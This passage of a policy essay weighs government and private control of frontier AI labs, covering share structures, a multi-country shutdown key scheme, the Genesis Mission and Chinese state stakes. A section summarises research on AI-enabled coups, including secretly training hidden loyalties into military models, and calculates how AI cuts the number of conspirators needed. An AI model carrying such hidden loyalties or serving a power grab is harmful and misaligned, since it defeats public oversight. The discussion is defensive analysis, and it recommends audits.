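Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued 900 million shares of the first class, 90 million of the second and 10 million of the third, and paid the same dividend on every share, holders of the third class, who might be its founders, would collect 1 percent of the dividends and cast 85 percent of the votes. Anthropic's listing moved it closer to Bostrom's model by giving the public a stake in its profits,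 but because of its founders' special shares, the public gained little say over what it trains.

The government's promise is hard to enforce because a later Congress could break it. One of Bostrom's remedies would let other countries switch off the company's data centers. For example, nine countries could hold keys, and the data centers would run only while at least four of them kept sending a signal. Six would have to stop to shut the data centers down, so no single country could sabotage the company. But the US government is unlikely to let foreign governments disable a system that its armed forces use.

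A dual veto also works best with only a few companies, because rivals can undercut one company's refusal, but a single company would leave the government without another supplier. Bostrom does not recommend a number. He adds that normal regulation may be too slow to keep up with fast progress, so officials might have to meet the company constantly or work inside it. This would help them see what the company was doing, but it would also give the company more chances to win them over.

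### Paying only for the finished model

In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed backed several Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Pfizer paid for its own development and signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses. The government would pay only after the Food and Drug Administration allowed the vaccine's use. A government could similarly promise to buy an AI model that finds and repairs flaws in hospital software without helping attackers. The government would not need to watch the lab's engineers, because a lab that failed would receive nothing.

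The payment has to be large enough to attract several labs. Suppose an attempt costs each lab $200 million and has a 50 percent chance of success. One lab would accept a promise of $400 million. If three labs try and the government pays only one of those that succeed, each lab is less likely to be paid, so the government has to offer about $686 million. Its chance of getting a working model rises from 50 to 87.5 percent.

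Vaccine makers also had to satisfy the FDA, which could keep a product off the market. No American agency has that power over AI models, so the ministry that wanted the model would also judge whether it was safe. The ministry would have to describe the product in advance, which is easier for a vaccine than for a general-purpose model.

The company keeps control of what it sells after it has supplied the government. Moderna developed its COVID-19 vaccine with government scientists and a lot of public money. In 2023, after the government stopped buying doses for everyone, Moderna set a list price of almost $130 a dose, about five times what the government had last paid. A lab could likewise deliver a safe model for hospitals and then sell a riskier version to someone else, unless the contract forbade it.

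### The project that already exists

The Genesis Mission has little in common with the Manhattan Project beyond ambition, though President Trump compared the two in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that created it. Genesis uses federal scientific data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and commercial clouds to train models for research and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The energy secretary runs it, and the president's science adviser provides overall leadership. It gives the government no say over what OpenAI or Anthropic trains for its own customers.

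The order directed the energy secretary to write rules on who owns discoveries, including those from experiments run by AI. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, project teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them. That right does not let the government decide who else may use an invention, which would matter if a project discovered something dangerous.

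The Genesis Mission's first-year portfolio included 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). On 8 October 2026, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the mission. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. Anthropic made its pledge three days after the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using the company's products.

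FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's November draft would cap Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. Nvidia's pledge alone is more than twice that amount. Some 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion in total, so companies supply roughly a third of the announced resources. Lawmakers had until 11 December to agree on a budget or extend temporary funding.

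The companies' pledges are mostly computing time and access to models, which the companies probably value at the prices they charge. If serving a model costs a lab 40 percent of what it charges, a $150 million pledge costs it $60 million. In return, scientists learn to use the lab's tools, which may make it expensive for an agency to switch later.

Genesis still gives the government a growing staff who train models themselves and can tell when a company's claims are exaggerated, expertise it otherwise lacks in its dealings with the labs. Their independence would be safer if Congress paid for more of the computing. The report of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, due around February 2027, could still lead to a larger official project.

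### How China steers companies it does not own

The Chinese Communist Party's rules call for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to support one. In private companies, these organisations give the party a source of information and a way to pass on its wishes, though they usually don't run the business.

State bodies can also buy a small stake that carries special rights. In 2021 an entity owned by state institutions bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao AI models, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Another state-backed investor took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Both subsidiaries handled media and online content, so these cases are better evidence of state control over what people can read and watch than over AI training.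 State influence over AI start-ups more often comes through funding. In March 2025, for example, investors backed by several city governments put large sums into Zhipu, a leading Beijing lab.

A director appointed by the state can learn things that no contract would require the company to disclose. The state gets this access without paying for the lab or driving away its founders. But city governments that invest in a lab want it to succeed and may be reluctant to restrain it. State involvement also makes foreign customers suspicious. Fear of Chinese state influence was a major reason Congress passed a 2024 law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business.

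Officials also cannot make a bad technical choice work. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had encouraged DeepSeek, a private lab, to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

The US government, like China's, now uses small stakes with special rights. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a "golden share" that lets the president veto plant closures and other decisions. A similar share in a frontier lab could let the government block a sale to foreigners or a move abroad. It would also give the president a permanent way to punish a lab that criticized him.

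### Who watches the officials?

If the state owns the lab, no company can refuse a lawful order, hide a poor test result to protect its sales, or lobby to weaken the rules. But officials are agents too. They are supposed to act for the public, which can see very little of a secret project. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed. Harry Truman learned its purpose only after he became president.

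Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most alarming version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some refuse. AI systems that can do this work might remove that need. The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into models that the armed forces later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

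Suppose a plot needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004 percent. If AI reduces the number needed to 20, the chance rises to 82 percent. Real plotters choose loyal people and frighten the others, so the first figure is too low, but AI would still reduce the number who have to agree.

Davidson and colleagues recommend independent audits of models for hidden loyalties, written rules on how officials may use the models, and access to them for several branches of government. They would avoid a single centralized project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

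Supporters of a government project reply that private control is no more accountable. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that the chief executive of a lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He points out that the US military could already seize power, and that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for more than two centuries. The labs' safeguards have a much shorter and worse record. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Americans can vote out a president but not a chief executive. Davidson and colleagues accept much of this, since the people they warn could seize power include company executives as well as heads of state.

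However, a chief executive has no army or prosecutors, and the government can investigate a company more easily than anyone can investigate a secret part of the government. Two separate organisations are therefore safer than one if each can refuse the other. Suppose officials try to misuse a model in one year out of ten. If the company that controls it goes along half the time, the yearly risk of misuse falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. If companies have learned from Anthropic's exclusion to go along nine times out of ten, private ownership reduces the risk only to 9 percent.

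Private ownership also helped the public learn of the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic, because a company with its own lawyers and reputation disputed them openly. An engineer on a classified state project could go to prison for telling a newspaper about concerns over mass surveillance. If a government built its own models, a body outside the executive branch that the president could not dismiss, such as a court or a congressional committee with its own technical staff, would need to be able to read the records of how officials used them.
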